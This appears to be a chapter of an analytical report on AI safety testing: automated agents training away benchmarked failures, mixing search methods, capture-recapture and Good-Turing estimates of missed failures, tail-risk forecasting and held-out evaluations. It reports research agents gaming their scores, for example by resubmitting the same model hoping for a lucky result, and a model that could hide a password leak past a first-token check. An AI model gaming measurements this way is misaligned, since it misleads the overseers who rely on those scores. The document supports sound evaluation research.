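Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study shows how quickly AI agents can reduce a failure once it can be measured. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already covered, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and checked the score.

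On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (1 − result before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method therefore couldn't score well by improving results on only one benchmark.

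The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in conversations run by the auditing agent Petri, which wasn't used to choose them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the 85% figure is the best of many noisy scores.

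This calculation leaves out any failure without a benchmark. If a training method doubled the rate of a failure other than the ten with benchmarks, the method's score would stay the same unless the change also affected the checks on general ability. The Petri audits are good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks, but they looked for the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

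The agents sometimes gamed the measures they did have. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a method the study reported, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid being caught.

### Giving a new failure a judge

One reply is that developers can add to the list of measured failures. People who review a wide range of conversations, or read users' complaints, can notice a new kind of failure. The developer can then define it, build a test and train against it. If agents can reduce a measured failure within days, most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the failure and building a good test for it.

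OpenAI did something like this when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the results of the new tests for two 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The August version scored 88% on protecting personal data, but 27% on mental health and 51% on emotional reliance. The October version scored 93% on mental health and 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Language models also grade these tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, so the grading may also miss some failures.

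Human reviewers need a broad brief to find new kinds of failure. At the 2024 DEF CON convention, people judged every reported flaw in a language model by hand. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from the event that automation can't decide which failures to look for. But the organisers accepted a flaw only if it clearly contradicted the model's published description, so a harm the description left out might not have qualified.

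Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. That would shorten the delay between noticing a failure and testing for it, but incident reports still depend on people knowing that something went wrong. If the shop's model refuses a customer's refund but approves similar requests from people who write better English, the customer can't see those approvals and so has nothing to report.

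## How should methods be combined, and how can the remainder be estimated?

Some failures survive because nobody recognises them. Many others survive only because the developer relied on one search method when another would have found them. Splitting a fixed budget between methods can catch more of these, provided the methods miss different failures.

### Methods that miss different things

Suppose the shop's model has three failure regions, each with a failure rate of 0.001, and the shop can afford 1,000 tests. Human testers and a trained attacker cost the same per test. The testers hit region A with probability 0.01 per test and never hit region B, while the attacker does the reverse. Both hit region C with probability 0.002. Multiplying each failure rate by the chance that every test misses the region gives the average failure probability that remains after repairs:

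| Region | 1,000 human tests | 1,000 attacker tests | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | almost 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00001 |
| B | 0.00100 | almost 0 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.00014 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| Total | 0.00114 | 0.00114 | 0.00015 |

With the split budget, the model fails nearly eight times less often, because 500 tests by the right method are enough to find A or B. Splitting the budget doesn't help with region C, because both methods are equally good at finding it. If the attacker had the same detection rates as the testers, and so never hit B either, the split would leave a failure rate of 0.00114, the same as either method alone.

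For each region, splitting the budget evenly leaves the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of what the two methods would each leave with the full budget. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so a developer who can't tell which method is better loses nothing on average by splitting. The split can still do worse than the better method alone. If the attacker never hit any of the three regions, the split would leave 0.0014, compared with 0.0011 for human testers alone.

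### Which method first

In this calculation, the order of the two methods does not affect the final result, but it matters if the developer may have to stop early.

In Pizza and Strigini's example, targeted testing caught up with operational testing after 16,384 tests. The first targeted test was slightly more likely than the first operational test to hit a failure region, but it was expected to cut the failure rate by only 0.0135%, compared with 0.17% for the operational test, because operational testing tends to hit the large regions. After one or two thousand operational tests, the large regions are probably gone, and targeted testing is then almost seven times as likely as operational testing to hit any given small region.

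Pizza and Strigini compared only undivided campaigns, but their formulas also give the result of switching between methods:

| Campaign of 16,384 tests | Failure probability after 3,000 tests | Failure probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Operational only | 0.00034 | 0.00026 |
| Targeted only | 0.00157 | 0.00026 |
| 3,000 operational, then targeted | 0.00034 | 0.00006 |
| Targeted, then 3,000 operational | 0.00157 | 0.00006 |

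Either mixture is more than four times as reliable as a single method. Starting with operational testing gets most of the benefit early. The mixtures also leave a large region in about one program in 2,500, compared with one in ten for targeted testing alone.

In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) proposed an approach to overcome the limits of operational testing for programs that must be very reliable. They reported that it achieved better reliability in probability calculations and simulations.

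The best choice also depends on how program quality varies. Pizza and Strigini compared populations of programs with the same average failure rate. In one, each large failure region was present or absent independently of the others. In another, one program in ten had all ten large regions and the rest had none. After 8,192 targeted tests, 4.1% of programs in the first population still had at least two large regions, compared with 8.9% in the second. After the same number of operational tests, almost no programs in either population still had two or more. A developer who suspects that a model is either quite good or very bad therefore has more reason to start with operational testing.

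This order isn't always best. In the 20-region program that Frankl and colleagues imagined, targeted testing was good at finding the one large region and took the early lead. A more general rule is to use whichever method is currently expected to reduce the failure rate most per test, and to switch when it finds few failures or only trivial ones.

These calculations assume that a repair removes one region and leaves the others unchanged. If training on the first method's failures also changes what the second method can find, the order of the methods could also affect the final result. The cross-tests on language models compared different sets of training failures but didn't vary the order of the searches, so they don't show whether order matters. An auditing agent explored less on its own when given Petri's transcripts, which is some evidence against letting one search guide another.

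### Counting what two searches both found

After the searches, the developer needs to estimate how many failures the searches missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture.

Suppose one team of testers finds 40 failures in the shop's model. A second team, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 were also among the first team's 40. The second team's finds serve as a sample of all the failures. The first team had found 12 of those 30, or 40%, so it had probably found about 40% of the total:

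estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose the model has 50 easy failures, of which each team finds 70%, and 150 hard ones, of which each finds 4%. Each team then finds about 41 failures, with about 25 in common. The formula gives a total of 68, but the true number is 200. In the extreme case, there are failures that neither team can find. These don't change either team's count or the overlap, so the model could contain a thousand of them without affecting the estimate.

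*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of capture-recapture on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. A later review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues), found that most software research on the method had evaluated it, and called for more experience of using it in practice.

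Searches that look in different places cause the opposite error and make the estimate too high. If the teams had found only two failures in common, the estimate would be 600. The most useful combinations for finding failures are therefore among the worst for this formula. Two teams using the same method would give a more sensible estimate, but only of the failures that method can reach.

The developer also has to decide when two findings are the same failure. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this difficulty and the lack of independence as reasons why capture-recapture doesn't work for fuzzing. For the shop, thirty leaks about parcels might be thirty failures or one. The estimate will be enormous if the shop counts every message separately, because the teams will have found almost no failures in common, and it will be one if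 the shop counts all leaks as the same failure.

Repairing failures between the two searches invalidates the calculation. If the shop fixes the first team's 40 failures before the second team starts, the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a procedure in which code reviewers leave the flaws they find unfixed, to see whether testers also find them. It warns that the estimate may be of little value if developers are changing the code quickly.

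A developer can easily keep a copy of the old model for the second team to test. The estimate of 42 failures that neither team found then describes the old model, and training may have changed the number. The second team's results can also help estimate that change. The first team missed an estimated 60 failures, and the second team found 18 of them. If the developer trains only on the first team's 40 and nine of the second team's 18 disappear, carry-over has probably removed about half of the 60. About 30 would remain, plus any that training has added. This estimate has the same weakness as the original, because the 18 are probably easier to find than the other 42.

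### Failures seen only once

Good-Turing estimation needs only one search. It estimates the chance that the next test will reveal something new:

chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Suppose the shop replays 10,000 conversations and finds 30 kinds of failure, six of which appear exactly once. The estimate is 6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0006. This is reasonable because, if we remove each conversation from the sample in turn, exactly six show a kind of failure that the other 9,999 don't, assuming no conversation shows more than one kind.

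Since these conversations come from real use, the shop can expect about six in every 10,000 new ones to show a kind of failure it hasn't seen. If the tests came from a fuzzer, the same estimate would apply only to new inputs from that fuzzer.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing, treating each path through a program as a species that the fuzzer might discover. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, counting bugs would give an estimate of zero, because the estimate depends on how many have been seen exactly once. *STADS* instead counts paths or other pieces of behaviour, so the chance of reaching anything new is an upper limit on the chance of reaching a new bug. In trials on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates had fairly low bias.

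A fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*), so even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only reachable code. With OSS-Fuzz's incomplete build of SQLite, the estimate could have fallen to zero without the fuzzer reaching the bug that Big Sleep found.

Fuzzers that learn as they go save promising inputs and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially underestimate the risk for those that do. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. A trained attacker also changes what it tries as it learns, so a similar problem probably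 arises there.

The estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run of a program takes a rare path and reaches over a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of seeing something new becomes an impossible 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value.

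Repairs during the search also distort the estimate. If the shop fixes each kind of failure as soon as it appears, no kind can appear twice. All 30 kinds would then count as seen once, and the estimate would rise from 0.0006 to 0.003, although the true chance of finding something new would be the same. Failures that training adds late in the search make the estimate too low, because the early tests could not reveal them. As with capture-recapture, the shop gets a more accurate estimate by finishing the search on one version before repairing anything.

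### Forecasting from near misses

Both methods use only the failures that happened. But a language model can answer the same message in different ways, so a message that got a safe reply may still have a 1% chance of producing a leak. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst message in a much larger deployment is to produce a leak.

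They first estimate the probability p that each test message produces the failure, and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise by about the same amount each time the number of messages grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In this invented example, the score rises by 0.5 with each step:

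| How rare the message is | Score | Chance of a leak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, among other things. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings for this test, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average request.

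They also used the forecasts to choose between two attackers, one of which wrote better attacks but cost more. Across 223 settings, the forecasts identified the more effective use of the budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could similarly run a small trial of each search method to decide how to divide a budget between them.

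The method assumes that the test messages and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt, or deployments more than 1,000 times as large as the test.

A later test was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, because the line describes only the ordinary inputs. For example, if no message in the shop's test sample comes from two people who share an address, the near misses in that sample may give no sign of the shared-address leak.

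Measuring the probabilities can also take a great deal of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this by steering a model toward harmful replies and then correcting for the steering. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events in small models that happen between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Some estimators searched for inputs that cause the event, often found none and returned zero. Another tended to overestimate the probability. It did better than the others when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, but usually did worse when they penalised both errors about equally. For a leak of home addresses, the shop might reasonably prefer the estimator that tends to overestimate.

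### Keeping one method back

Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the score depended only on the first token (a word or part of one) of its reply. The model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply, so the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models, a check not used in training. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

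A developer can also hold back a whole search method from training and use it only for testing, as when the shop brings in human testers who have never seen the red-team model's attacks. This is a stricter check than holding back some of the model's attacks, because those would share patterns with the ones used in training, as GPT-Red's did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A clean result from the held-out method means little unless the method can find failures. The shop can check this by also giving the testers the untrained model, without telling them which model is which.

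The check becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if no held-out failure enters the training data. Suppose the shop trains 20 versions of its model that all leak on 5% of the testers' messages. It tries 200 messages on each and releases the version with the fewest leaks. By luck, that version will typically show about five leaks instead of ten, so the shop will report a leak rate of about 2.5% for a model that is no safer than the others. Testing the chosen version again with new messages would correct the estimate.

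New messages won't help if the shop keeps adjusting its training until the human testers find fewer leaks. It might change the mix of examples, see the leak rate fall, and change the mix again. Over many rounds, the shop selects training methods that do well against these particular testers, so their results guide training almost as directly as if they had supplied the examples.

The shop also can't ignore a serious leak found by a held-out method, and once it trains on that leak, it needs a different search method for the next check. Training on half of what the testers found and keeping the rest for evaluation wouldn't avoid this, because it would only measure whether the training carries over to other leaks found by the same method.

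Real use provides one more check, though any failures it reveals have already affected users. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the failure rates in real use. The forecasts were not fully independent of the release, because they included a change made to the method after GPT-5.4 came out. Publishing forecasts before release, and the results afterwards, would let outsiders judge how far to trust a developer's tests.

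### What system cards disclose

To judge a safety score, a reader needs to know whether the search behind it also influenced training. System cards from 2026 give part of this information. The table of contents of one that Anthropic published in June lists external red teaming, adaptive attackers, a live bug bounty (in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws), an automated audit and a review of the training data. A list like this shows how widely a developer searched, but not which methods also supplied training examples.

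Evaluation results sometimes feed into training. In June, Anthropic reported that changes to the standing instructions on its Claude website had largely dealt with some child-safety problems found in its new models, and that it was working to address them in the training of future ones. This is sensible, but the same tests will be a weaker check on those future models. In April, Anthropic said more generally that its findings on Claude Mythos Preview would inform the release of later models and their safeguards.

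Tests run by outsiders are the most likely candidates for a held-out method. One example is a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, on which Mythos 5 had the best result yet. But an outside benchmark is held out only if the developer neither trains on similar attacks nor uses the score to choose between versions.

OpenAI's cards report scores on its hard prompts under the name Challenging Prompts, and Williams and colleagues explain that these come from earlier failures.

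Developers recognise that tests can become less informative with use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting", which means optimising for a measure until it stops measuring what people care about. In September, Anthropic classed a test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

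Developers could answer most of the remaining questions by including a short table in each card. For every search method, the table would show whether the developer added the failures it found to the training data, whether the developer used its scores to choose between versions or training methods, and how many earlier models the developer had tested with it.
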